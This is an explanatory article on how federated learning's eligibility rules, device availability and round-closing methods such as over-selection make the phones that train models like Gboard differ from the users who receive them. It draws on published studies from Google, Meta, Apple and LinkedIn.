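# When the devices and people that train a model differ from those who use it

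## Training on users' devices and the people a model serves

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stays on users' devices. Each device computes a model update from its own data, and a server combines the updates. Companies use it mainly for private data such as typed text, and they generally let a phone train only when its owner won't notice. Some phones meet that condition every night and others rarely do, but all of them receive the finished model.

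Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is a well-documented case. In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) described how Google trained a Gboard model that suggests the next word from those just typed. A phone could contribute only if it had at least 2 gigabytes of memory and was charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), who described the underlying system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, found that phones are most likely to be idle and charging at night. To train the keyboard model, about 1.5 million phones in North America processed 600 million sentences over four or five days. Google kept the model to 1.4 megabytes because it had to run on cheap phones as well as expensive ones, so people whose phones never trained it could still get its suggestions. The conditions for training have barely changed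 since. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* still lists charging, Wi-Fi and a phone that is not in use.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). In the paper, a client is a device that holds data and may take part in training. In some later applications, a client is an organisation, such as a hospital. FedAvg runs in rounds of five steps each.

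1. Select. The server picks a subset of the clients that have reported themselves ready. Gboard needed between 100 and 500 updates to close a round.
2. Send. Every selected client downloads the same current model, $w_t$, where $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $t$ for the round.
3. Train locally. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's errors on its own $n_k$ examples. The result is its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. A Gboard phone worked through about 400 sentences on average.
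4. Return. The client sends back the changes to the parameters. The sentences stay where they are.
5. Average. The server combines the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients whose models arrived in round $t$. Suppose only two phones report, one with 900 sentences and one with 100. Local training has moved one parameter to 0.5 on the first phone and 0.1 on the second, so its new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The averaged model then becomes the starting point for the next round. For Gboard, a round took two or three minutes, and training needed 3,000 rounds.

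Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins by sending clients the same model. Letting clients do more work between averages cut the number of rounds, and so the number of exchanges over slow connections, by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with combining a single gradient step from each client.

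The formula sums only over clients that returned an update, so if a phone was off its charger all evening, its owner's typing has no effect on that round.

### How many devices take part

Federated learning on phones is called "cross-device", to distinguish it from training across a handful of organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gave typical orders of magnitude for cross-device training.

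| Quantity | Typical range |
|---|---|
| Devices in the population | 1 million to 10 billion |
| Devices selected for one round | 50 to 5,000 |
| Devices that ever take part in training one model | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Rounds until the model stops improving | 500 to 10,000 |
| Training time | 1 to 10 days |

The ranges cover many applications, so dividing one row by another gives only a rough estimate of the share of devices that ever take part in training. The low ends of the ranges suggest one device in ten and the high ends one in a thousand, either of which would mean that most devices never train the model.

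Google has since published an exact count for one model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, followed a Japanese-language Gboard model through 3,000 rounds of training over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. In total, 8.5 million different phones filled about 19.5 million places in those rounds, a little over two each on average. Google's servers recorded 35.5 million available phones in the same period, so 23.9% of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The true share of users is probably lower, because the 35.5 million includes only phones that connected at least once while on Wi-Fi, plugged in and with enough battery.

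Those figures describe a system that Google was already replacing. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the model is trained on protected server hardware. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition that its researchers proposed in 2024. Most research on who takes part concerns the original design, in which training happens on the phone.

Cross-device training is now common in consumer software. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Gboard, the largest documented user, trains models for word completion, correction and prediction this way. Google also uses the method to improve how devices recognise "Hey Google", though its *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes the setting for this as off by default. *Private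 Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's use of the method for the model that decides which app should handle a spoken request such as "play some music". Devices with suitable data train the model, and Apple then sends the updated version to all users.

### Training population and deployment population

The training population is the set of users or devices whose data shape the model, weighted by how much each contributes. The deployment population is the set of those that receive the finished model, weighted by how much each uses it.

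A phone that trains in three rounds counts roughly three times as much in the training population as a phone with the same amount of text that trains once. A phone that never trains doesn't count, however much its owner types. The training population differs from the population the model serves mainly because phones differ in whether, and how often, they take part. FedAvg's weighting by data size does not by itself create a difference, since a person who types more supplies more examples and also uses the keyboard more.

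A little notation makes this precise. Write $x$ for an input (the words typed so far) and $y$ for its label, meaning the correct output (the word the user goes on to type). Let $P_i(x,y)$ be the distribution of such pairs on device $i$, $q_i$ the device's share of the training and $u_i$ its share of the use. The data behind the model and the data in use are then two different mixtures of the same ingredients, and the difference between them is

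$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) - P_{\text{deploy}}(x,y) = \sum_i (q_i - u_i)\, P_i(x,y)$$

The difference is zero if every device holds the same kind of data, or if every device trains in proportion to its use. Neither condition holds for a keyboard, but in a large population the difference is also close to zero when the gaps $q_i - u_i$ are unrelated to what people type, because the over-counted and under-counted phones cancel out among users who type similar things.

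A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it handles in use is called dataset shift. It has three basic forms, which can occur together.

The inputs can change while the right answer to each input stays the same. People who charge their phones overnight on home Wi-Fi might write more long messages and fewer web searches than other people, even if everyone finishes a given phrase in the same way. Google measured the effect of a difference in inputs for Gboard, though the difference arose from a different kind of selection. Google also trained a copy of the next-word model on a server, using snippets from users who agreed to share what they typed in Google's own apps. Web input made up 35% of those snippets but only 5% of the text stored on the training phones, where 16% came from social media apps. The two models had nearly the same accuracy on the server snippets, where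 the top suggestion was correct for 16.5% of words with the server model and 16.4% with the federated model. On the phones' own text, the figures were 15.0% for the server model and 15.8% for the federated model.

That result is only suggestive, because Google had also cut the server snippets short and the two models used different training procedures. The scores on phones also came from devices that met the conditions for training, so they are weak evidence about users whose devices did not. But in Google's live tests on ordinary users, the federated model kept a small lead on a related measure, 5.82% against 5.76%.

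The frequencies of the labels can change between training and use. In autocorrection, which is a clearer example than next-word prediction, the input is a string of keystrokes and the label is the word the person meant. People may mistype "Osaka" in much the same ways everywhere, but some people mean to type it far more often than others. A model trained where the word is rare will too often correct a garbled "Osaka" to another word.

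The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input has a different right answer. After "let's take the", a Londoner may want "tube" and a New Yorker "subway". The relation can also change over time. Ji and colleagues' federated model sent 89.86% of requests straight to the correct app, compared with 89.18% for an older model that Apple had trained on server data. They attribute the gain mainly to changes in users' behaviour since Apple collected the older data. For example, if users who say "play some music" now want a different app, the old model will choose the wrong one even though it saw that request many times in training.

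Some of these forms do more damage than others. A shift in inputs alone would not harm a model that predicted well on every kind of text. Gboard's next-word model, with 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, was too small for that, and such a model tends to predict best on the kinds of text that are common in its training data. A change in the relation between input and label is harder to overcome, because even a larger model can't predict which of two users wants "tube" and which wants "subway" if nothing in its input distinguishes them.

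### What counts as participation bias

Discussions of federated learning often conflate three conditions with different consequences: clients hold different data, each training round uses only a small sample of clients, and a client's chance of taking part may depend on its data. Only the third produces participation bias, a systematic difference between the training and deployment populations.

Clients' data normally differs, and McMahan and colleagues assumed from the start that no single user's data would represent the population. If the server chooses clients at random and each computes one gradient step, the expected update is still the one that the whole population's data would give. With many local steps, differences between clients can move the averaged model away from the one that best fits the population. This can happen even when every client takes part, so it is a separate problem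 from having unrepresentative participants.

Drawing a small random sample of phones in each round adds noise, but the noise averages out over many rounds. Suppose that 10% of a keyboard's users write British English and each round draws 500 phones at random. A typical round will include about 50 British phones, give or take seven. After 3,000 rounds, or 1.5 million draws, the British share of all draws will be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 10%.

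Now suppose that British phones are half as likely as the others to be available when the server selects phones. Their share of the training then settles at about 5.3% instead, and more rounds only bring it closer to that figure. Unequal chances don't by themselves make the training population unrepresentative. If a coin toss had decided which phones trained twice as often, participation would be just as uneven, but the training population would still type like everyone else.

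McMahan and colleagues pointed out that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times. But they set the matter aside and ran their experiments on a fixed set of clients from which the server chose at random. In the Japanese Gboard run, by contrast, phones that were available more often, or when few other phones were, were more likely to be selected, according to Daly and colleagues' 2026 account.

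Whether unequal participation harms anyone depends on how closely it is related to the data on users' devices. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that FedAvg assumes equal participation and that Google's conditions for taking part could introduce bias. To guard against this, they tested each finished model on live users before release. They reported no problem up to 2019, but expected results to vary with the application and the population. A live test includes people whose phones never trained the model, but if its result is averaged over all users, a gain for the majority can hide a loss for a small group.

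## Which devices are allowed to train

To join a round, a phone must meet the eligibility rules, the conditions that a company sets for training on its users' devices. Companies adopt most of these rules to protect users from slow phones, flat batteries and data charges. The rules also restrict whose data can reach the model, and whether a phone meets them often depends on its owner's income, habits and country.

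Avent and colleagues divide the conditions into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints must be met for training to happen at all. The device must be on, able to reach the server, and permitted by its operating system to run the computation. Soft constraints are choices that keep training from costing users money or getting in their way. A company might require that a phone be idle, charging or above a certain battery level, on an unmetered network, and not running another federated task. It could relax any of these if it accepted some expense or inconvenience for its users. Some conditions, such as memory, fall in between, because a phone with too little to train one model may have enough for a smaller one.

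### The rules and the people they leave out

*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes an early Gboard project that trained a model to decide when the keyboard should show a suggested search. A phone had to meet the four conditions that Google set for next-word prediction (charging, idle, on an unmetered network and with at least 2 gigabytes of memory). It also had to run Android 5.0 or later and have its language and region set to American or Canadian English.

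The charging rule protects the battery, since training uses power that the owner may need later. It leaves out people without a dependable electricity supply, including many users in developing countries, as Yang, Andrew and colleagues point out. The rule can also favour older phones, because a phone with a worn battery needs charging more often. For this reason, the same researchers suspected that some of the phones training during the day were older.

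Some companies may prefer a minimum battery level. In *FLINT*, a paper on a federated learning platform at LinkedIn, Wang, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argued that phones needn't be charging to run small models, but should run processor-intensive ones only with more than 80% of their battery left. Such a rule would tend to exclude people who let their batteries run low.

Phones have to be idle to train because training competes with whatever the owner is doing. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that Google's software also abandons a training job if the owner picks up the phone. People who use their phones almost constantly, including while charging, are therefore less likely to contribute to training. A heavy user of the keyboard has a large share of the use, $u_i$, but may have a small share of the training, $q_i$.

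Devices must be on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi, because an owner on a mobile plan might have to pay to download the model and upload the update. In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues warned that this rule could cause bias, since most people in some countries rarely have access to an unmetered network. They also listed the rules on charging, memory and Android version as possible causes. If most speakers of a language live in a country where unmetered access is rare, a keyboard model for that language would learn mainly from the minority with Wi-Fi.

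Training takes more memory than prediction because the phone has to store intermediate results as well as the model. The 2-gigabyte minimum for training excluded the cheapest phones, but Yang, Andrew and colleagues released their model to phones with any amount of memory. Some people therefore received suggestions from a model that their phones could never have helped to train. Avent and colleagues warn that making a model more complex to improve its accuracy further disadvantages phones with little memory. Wang and colleagues advise engineers to relax any hardware rule that makes the model work worse for people with older phones.

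Operating system rules exist because old software may lack functions that a training job needs. Google found that the training software on some phones was many months older than the version its engineers were using. It converted jobs to run on older versions, but some changes needed complex workarounds. Apple's system can also limit a training task to particular versions, according to Ji and colleagues. LinkedIn's engineers can't test a model on everything, because there are close to 8,000 types of device and more than 150 operating system versions. Wang and colleagues describe testing models on a selection of popular phones and tablets, old and new, and using the results to list the devices that may train. Version rules mostly leave out people whose phones no longer receive updates.

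A locale rule uses a phone's language and region settings to find people who write in the language the model is meant to learn. A rule for American English misses anyone who types it on a phone set to Spanish, and it can admit people the company did not intend to include. Many phones in and around India came with American English as the default, and their owners never changed it, so those phones helped train Google's search suggestion model. Google fixed this in later versions of its system. It released the model under the same locale rule, so those phones may well have received it too. If so, the training population was closer to the population the model served than to the one Google intended.

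Companies can add other conditions. Google accepts only phones that pass an Android check for genuine devices and apps, which makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the model but probably excludes some phones with modified software. LinkedIn's platform lets engineers filter by the age and reputation of a user's account, and a minimum account age would exclude new members. A phone also needs suitable data. In Apple's system, it must have at least one valid training record, which exists only if the user has given explicit feedback.

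### Availability profiles

A phone has to meet all the rules at the same time. Avent and colleagues describe the result as a function $A_i(t)$, the availability profile of device $i$, which varies over time and differs from device to device. In the simplest version, it equals 1 when the device may train and 0 when it may not:

$$A_i(t) = c_i^{\text{charging}}(t) \times c_i^{\text{idle}}(t) \times c_i^{\text{unmetered}}(t) \times \cdots$$

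Each $c$ is 1 if the device meets that condition at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, so failing one condition makes the product zero. Conditions such as memory hardly change during a phone's life, while charging and network access can change within minutes.

Suppose one person's phone is on home Wi-Fi from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m., on its charger from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and untouched from midnight to 6:30 a.m. It meets all three conditions only from midnight to 6:30 a.m., so it is available for 27% of the day. Another person charges a phone at work from 9 a.m. to noon, on a mobile connection, and leaves it idle and unplugged on home Wi-Fi every evening. That phone never trains because it meets each condition every day but never all three at once.

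The participation probability $p_i$ is the chance that client $i$ contributes to a given round. It is zero for a phone whose profile is always zero, so running more rounds will not include that phone. For other phones, it also depends on whether the server selects them and whether they finish in time.

The number of devices available at any moment is the sum of their individual profiles, $A(t) = \sum_i A_i(t)$. This total rises and falls with the time of day, and a company can observe it fairly easily. But the company can't tell from the total whether the same million phones are available every night or a different million each time. Avent and colleagues thought the biggest obstacle to research on this kind of bias was the lack of access to a representative set of devices or to a realistic description of their individual profiles. They suggested that companies could share such descriptions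 in a form that protects privacy.

### How many devices meet the rules

LinkedIn is one of the few companies that have published the effect of each rule separately. Wang and colleagues applied three conditions to the devices that used one of LinkedIn's mobile apps.

| Condition | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| On Wi-Fi | 70% |
| Battery at 80% or more | 34% |
| Operating system released in September 2019 or later | 93% |
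| All three | 22% |

Multiplying the three separate shares gives 0.70 × 0.34 × 0.93 = 0.221, or about 22%, which is almost the same as the share in the last row. This is the expected result if the conditions were unrelated, so that a phone with a full battery was no more likely than any other to be on Wi-Fi. If the same phones had tended to meet all the conditions, the combined share could have been as high as 34%. The battery rule excluded the most devices. Without it, about 65% of devices would have been eligible, assuming the other two conditions are also unrelated to each other.

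These figures show how many devices the rules exclude, but not whether the excluded users differ from the rest. A rule that excludes only 7% of devices can do more harm than one that excludes 78% at random. Suppose 5% of users write in a regional dialect, and the 7% rule excludes four-fifths of them because their phones are too old. The dialect writers who remain are 1% of all users, and the eligible users are 93%. Dialect writers therefore make up only about 1.1% of eligible users, down from 5% of all users.

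Wang and colleagues estimated phone availability at LinkedIn from logs of people using the app. As a worst case, they assumed that training might need permissions that a phone grants only while an app is open. Google's rules instead require that nobody is using the phone, so the LinkedIn figure of 22% is a poor guide to how many phones could train overnight. It also isn't comparable to the 23.9% for Google's Japanese keyboard model, which was the share of available phones that went on to contribute.

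### How long phones stay available

Much of the public evidence on individual phones comes from a single week in 2020. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses records from a popular keyboard app on Google Play. For a week from January 31, the app logged every change in a phone's charging state, battery level, network connection and screen lock, producing about 180 million entries from 136,000 phones. From these the researchers could work out when each phone was idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and so when it could have trained under rules like Google's.

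The record, which researchers call a trace, covers only people who installed one particular keyboard, mostly in Southeast Asia and Latin America, and who did not opt out of having their data included. Yang, Wang and colleagues accept that it may not represent other settings, but argue that federated learning always serves the users of a particular app and that the trace's overall patterns match those Google has reported. For the reason given above, a match in overall patterns is weaker evidence about individual phones.

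Yang, Wang and colleagues simulated training on these records and found that heavily used phones were less likely to report for training. Some phones started a job and then stopped meeting the rules. In about 46% of these interruptions the owner had begun using the phone, in 37% the phone had come off its charger, and in 18% the network had changed.

Later researchers have reused the trace with slightly different rules for when a phone counts as available. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) requires the phone to be charging and connected to the network, and reports that up to 70% of phones were available for less than ten minutes at a time. *FedScale* (2021), a set of tools for testing federated learning, requires only charging. Even under this looser rule, a typical period of availability was about as long as a training round, which takes a few minutes, so many phones would have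 had little time to spare.

*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) examines each phone's total availability, counting a phone as available when it was charging and on Wi-Fi, whether or not anyone was using it. Of 1,000 phones from the trace, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day. More than 600 were available less than half the time. Requiring phones to be idle as well could only reduce their availability.

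Most periods of availability are short, yet hundreds of the phones were available for at least half the time, probably because a few periods are very long. For example, a phone that gets four five-minute charges during the day and one eight-hour charge at night has mostly short periods, but it is available for more than a third of the day. Phones that get only the short charges have less chance to train.

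Recent measurements still vary widely, partly because "available" has no fixed meaning.

| Source | Phones | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* | 136,000 phones, 2020 trace | Charging, connected to network | Up to 70% available for under 10 minutes at a time |
| Behfar and Mortier | 1,000 phones from the same trace | Charging, on Wi-Fi | 21% available under 5% of the time |
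| Daly and colleagues | Japanese Gboard users | On Wi-Fi, plugged in, enough battery | 35.5 million available at least once in 38 days |

*Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses a different trace, from the mobile network measurement project MobiPerf, in which only about 10% to 22% of clients were available at a time. The paper aimed to test training methods under difficult conditions, so this range isn't necessarily typical.

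Google's count is the most recent from a working product, but it doesn't include the distribution across phones or the total number of users whose phones were never available. In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted data instead of training on it themselves, so they have much less work to do and rarely fail because of an interruption. Google received 17.8 million uploads in about six days, more than twice the number of phones that had contributed in 38 days under the old system. But the number of phones that became available over time was similar in both systems, so the new design reaches more of the phones that meet the conditions but does little for those that never do. Most of the available phones that hadn't uploaded by the time training began had no suitable data.

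### Whether availability is related to what people type

Yang, Wang and colleagues had text typed by the same people whose phones they had tracked, which most later users of their availability trace lack. They trained a next-word model twice, once with each person's text matched to that person's own availability, and once with the availability records shuffled among users. If availability were strongly related to what people typed, shuffling should have made a clear difference, but it made very little compared with replacing always-available phones with realistic availability.

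This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that the relation was weak among users of that keyboard. But the comparison used the model's overall accuracy, which could stay almost the same even if the model did much worse for a small group of users. It also covered only people who already used the same app, mostly in two regions.

The researchers published the availability records but kept the text private. Others who use these records must therefore supply their own data and decide how it relates to availability. Behfar and Mortier, for example, gave each simulated client pictures from only two categories of a standard image collection. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) criticises earlier analyses for assuming that availability and data are unrelated, then builds a relation between them into its own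 simulations. Such experiments can show what would happen if certain users were often missing, but not how common that is on real phones.

### People without a phone of their own

Some people are missing from training for reasons unrelated to eligibility rules. Avent and colleagues call differences that arise from how a system chooses and uses devices "system-induced bias". They distinguish it from bias already in the data, which can arise because some groups use their devices differently or are less likely to own one.

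Someone who can't afford a smartphone is in neither the training population nor the deployment population of a phone keyboard, so their absence isn't participation bias as defined here. It becomes a problem when a company treats its users' data as representative of people in general, or when cheaper phones bring in new users whose language the model has never learned. Relaxing the rules on Wi-Fi or charging would not help, because these people have no device to train on.

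Sharing a phone creates a less obvious gap. Avent and colleagues note that the assumption that each device has one user often fails, especially outside Western countries. If four family members share a phone, the server treats them as one client. A method that gives every device an equal chance to train would give each of them about a quarter of the chance that someone with their own phone gets.

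## How a training round favours fast devices

A phone that meets the eligibility rules can still fail to influence the model. It has to connect to the server, get a place in a round, finish its training and return an update before the round closes. Phones differ in their chances at each step, and slow phones do worst at returning an update in time.

### From connection to the close of a round

In Google's original system, as Bonawitz and colleagues describe it, an eligible phone contacts the server from time to time and waits. The server picks a random subset of the waiting phones, usually a few hundred, and tells the others when to try again. If too few phones connect before the selection period ends, the server abandons the round. Otherwise it sends each selected phone the current model and instructions for training it. The phones train and upload their updates, and the server closes the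 round when it has enough updates. If too few arrive before the deadline, the server abandons the round and none of the phones' work reaches the model.

On average, 6% to 10% of the selected phones dropped out because of computation errors, network failures or changes in eligibility. To make up for such losses, a server can start a round with more phones than it needs, which engineers call over-selection. Avent and colleagues give a formula for this. If the server needs $M$ updates and expects a fraction $d$ of the selected phones not to contribute, it should select

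$$M' = \frac{M}{1-d}$$

For 100 updates and a dropout rate of 10%, $M'$ is about 111. Google typically selected 130% of its target, enough to cover a dropout rate of about 23%. The larger margin lets the server ignore slow phones as well as replace those that drop out. If it selects 130 phones and 10 drop out, it can close the round after the fastest 100 have reported and discard the work of the other 20.

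In logs from one of Google's training populations, about 75% of training sessions ended with an accepted update. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the round had closed, so the server rejected its update. Interruptions ended only 2% of sessions.

### Which phones get into a round

Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias in this process. Selection bias affects which phones get into a round, and depends on when a phone is available and how many others are connected at the time. Survival bias affects which of the selected phones end up contributing.

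Their paper warns that phones connecting when few others do, such as those of night-shift workers, may be over-represented, and later that phones available only when the fewest phones are connected may be under-represented. These warnings seem contradictory, but both can happen because, as in the Japanese Gboard run, a phone's chance of selection rises as the number of connected phones falls, until there are too few to start a round. Suppose the server selects 130 phones for each round.

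| Phones connected | Chance that a given phone gets into the round |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 130 | 100% |
| Fewer than 130 | 0%, because no round starts |

How often a phone trains also depends on the number of rounds, and Google's server completed fewer rounds when fewer phones were available. If each round had places for 130 phones, and the server ran 20 rounds in a busy hour with 10,000 phones connected but only 4 in a quiet hour with 200 connected, a phone that stayed connected for the whole hour would get an average of 0.26 places in the busy hour and 2.6 in the quiet one. Phones that connect at quiet hours are thus over-represented as long as rounds keep running, but under-represented if rounds often fail to start. Google's server makes failed starts less likely in small populations by asking the phones it turns away to reconnect at about the same time as each other.

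### Which phones finish in time

Survival bias favours phones with good connections, fast processors, few other programs running and few examples to process. It also works against phones whose operating system stops the training, for example because the training uses too much memory.

A slow group can lose most of its influence this way. Suppose 20% of phones are slow and the server selects 130 phones at random to get 100 updates. On average, it selects 104 fast phones and 26 slow ones. If a tenth of each group drops out, about 94 fast phones and 23 slow ones can finish. If all the fast phones report first, the server accepts their 94 updates and only 6 from slow phones, so slow phones supply 6% of the updates instead of 20%. If only 10% of phones were slow, about 105 fast phones could finish, and a typical round would use no updates from slow phones.

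Real phones vary widely in speed, though they don't divide so neatly into groups. In *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024) measured how long phones took to train a model to recognise spoken keywords. The median was 26 seconds, and the slowest 1% of phones took 270 seconds or more. Some phones took longer because they had more examples, but each training step also took five to ten times as long on the slowest 1% of phones as on the median phone.

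Which people the model learns less from depends partly on why their phones are late. If the cause is old processors, it learns less from people with cheaper phones, and if the cause is the amount of data on the phone, it learns less from heavy users of the product.

A fixed deadline can exclude slow phones even without over-selection. In *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021) simulated about 1,500 training configurations, mostly with populations in which 55% of phones were low-end, 44% mid-range and 1% high-end. Low-end phones often missed the deadline. Extending the deadline improved accuracy at first, but further extensions helped little. When every phone had to make more passes over its data, so many were late that training failed in nearly all the realistic settings. Abandoned rounds and lost updates caused much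 of the damage, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of an unrepresentative mix of phones.

### Meta's Papaya experiment

*PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's federated learning system and reports the most detailed public test of over-selection on real phones. Meta used the system to train a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and had four minutes to train. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone's training, which is a strong reason for companies to avoid waiting.

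The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the server waited for every selected phone, up to the time limit. In the second, it selected 30% more phones than it needed and discarded the slowest. In the third, asynchronous training, phones reported whenever they finished and the server didn't wait for a complete round. The researchers ran each experiment three times, at the same time of day, and ran the synchronous and asynchronous versions simultaneously so that both could draw on the same phones.

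The results are in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. The table shows results after one million updates from phones, for all clients and for those at two percentiles of data volume.

| Method | All clients | 75th percentile | 99th percentile | Training time |
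|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for every phone | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.6 hours |
| Over-selection | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.6 hours |
| Asynchronous training | 57.32 | 55.71 | 38.51 | 18.3 hours |

Over-selection made training seven times faster but raised perplexity by 6.7% for clients overall and by 53% for clients with the most data. Huba and colleagues give the second increase as 53% in their introduction and 50% in their results, but the perplexities in the table show a 53% increase.

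Over-selection mainly harmed the clients with the most training examples, because their phones were often the slowest. When the server waited for every phone, the model predicted these clients' text much better than the average client's. With over-selection, it predicted their text no better than anyone else's. The experiment grouped clients by how much data they had, so it doesn't show how owners of old or cheap phones fared.

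### Asynchronous training and stale updates

Asynchronous training gave the lowest perplexity in every group and took about as long as over-selection. Papaya used FedBuff, which *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) introduced. A phone downloads the current model, trains it and uploads the changes, and another phone immediately takes its place. The server collects these updates in a buffer. Once it has $K$, it combines them to change the model and starts filling the buffer again. A slow phone's update arrives later, but the server still uses it.

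The drawback is that some updates are stale. While a slow phone is training, the server keeps changing the model, so the phone's update improves a version that the server has already replaced. An update's staleness is the number of times the server has changed the model since the phone downloaded it.

In one of Papaya's configurations, 1,300 phones trained at a time and $K$ was 100. About 1,300 updates would arrive in the time an average phone took to train, so the server would change the model about 13 times. A phone that took five times as long would return an update based on a model about 65 versions old. Papaya adjusts the weight of each update for its staleness. Engineers can also choose a larger $K$, which makes updates less stale, but the server then improves the model less often.

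Huba and colleagues checked whether the phones that contributed were representative by comparing them with the phones in the waiting method. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of participating clients was 6.6 percentage points for over-selection and 0.09 percentage points for asynchronous training. The waiting method included only eligible phones that finished within four minutes, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either method represents other phones and their users.

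A more representative mix explains only part of the gain in quality. Asynchronous training with a $K$ of 100 also updated the model far more often than the synchronous methods. When the researchers raised $K$ to 1,000 to remove this advantage, the training loss after ten hours was still 3.4% lower than with over-selection. Returning to a $K$ of 100 lowered it by another 3.5%.

Some later research finds that asynchronous training can itself favour fast clients, because they report more often and so have more influence on the model, even when the server uses a buffer. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides the error in each change to the model into three parts: noise from training on small samples of data, delay from stale models, and bias from combining updates from only some of the clients.

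This result probably differs from Papaya's because the same clients return more often. If clients start again as soon as they finish, one that needs a minute will contribute ten times as often as one that needs ten minutes. In Papaya, the server gave each free place to another available phone. It received one million updates from a population of nearly 100 million phones, so at most about 1% of the phones contributed, and fast phones had little opportunity to contribute repeatedly. The problem should be more serious in small populations, such as a group of hospitals.

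Chang and colleagues propose that the server keep the latest update from every client and average all of them each time a new one arrives. This removes the bias, but the server has to store an update for each client and rely on some very old ones, which would be difficult with millions of phones that rarely train.

Reducing the weight of stale updates protects the model from outdated information but makes fast clients more dominant, according to *Stragglers Can Contribute More* (2025). Even so, asynchronous training can be less biased than the synchronous systems that companies use. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) notes that many of those systems stop waiting once, say, 80% of clients have responded, whereas an asynchronous server can include even the slowest.

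### When slow clients hold different data

Excluding slow clients does the most harm when they hold data that others don't. Hard and colleagues tested this in simulations. In one task, a model learned to recognise handwritten characters, and only 800 of the 3,400 clients had examples of the digits 0 to 4. In one version, a client's speed depended only on chance and on how many examples it had. In the other, those 800 clients were also slower, with a median time of 152 seconds against 59 for the rest. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on the digits 0 to 4.

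They also ran the experiment with photographs and with posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Across the three tasks, over-selection usually did little harm, and sometimes improved accuracy, when a client's speed was unrelated to the kind of data it held. When the slow clients had distinctive data, over-selection generally reduced accuracy both on that data and overall, even though it was milder than Google's. For the handwriting task, the server selected 60 clients and kept the first 50 updates. Slow clients made up 24% of the population, so about 46 of the 60 would be fast, and the slow clients could supply as few as four of the 50 updates, or 8%.

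The training algorithm also affected how much worse the model performed. FedAdam is a version of FedAvg in which the server adjusts how large a change it makes to the model. In the Stack Overflow data, the slow clients were people who had written about mathematics or C++. The table shows how well the model predicted words in posts on those topics when speed depended only on chance and the amount of data.

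| Method | Accuracy on slow clients' topics | Simulated training time |
|---|---|---|
| FedAdam, waiting for every client | 25.6% | 42 days |
| FedAdam with over-selection | 24.9% | 4 days |
| FedAvg, waiting for every client | 23.7% | 41 days |
| FedAvg with over-selection | 20.9% | 5 days |
| FedBuff | 23.3% | 4 days |

In these simulations, FedBuff was fast on the two image tasks but learned little from the slow clients, and its accuracy varied greatly from one step to the next. Two differences from Papaya may explain the poor results. Meta's phones had four minutes to train, while some simulated clients took nearly an hour, so the simulated clients' updates could be much staler. Papaya also used FedAdam's adaptive method on the server. When Hard and colleagues added a similar method to FedBuff for the handwriting task, its accuracy improved significantly, including on the slow clients'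 digits.

The researchers also tried stopping each client's training after a fixed time and using whatever it had completed. This made FedAvg faster, but accuracy on the slow clients' data fell when that data was distinctive, because those clients had completed only part of their training.

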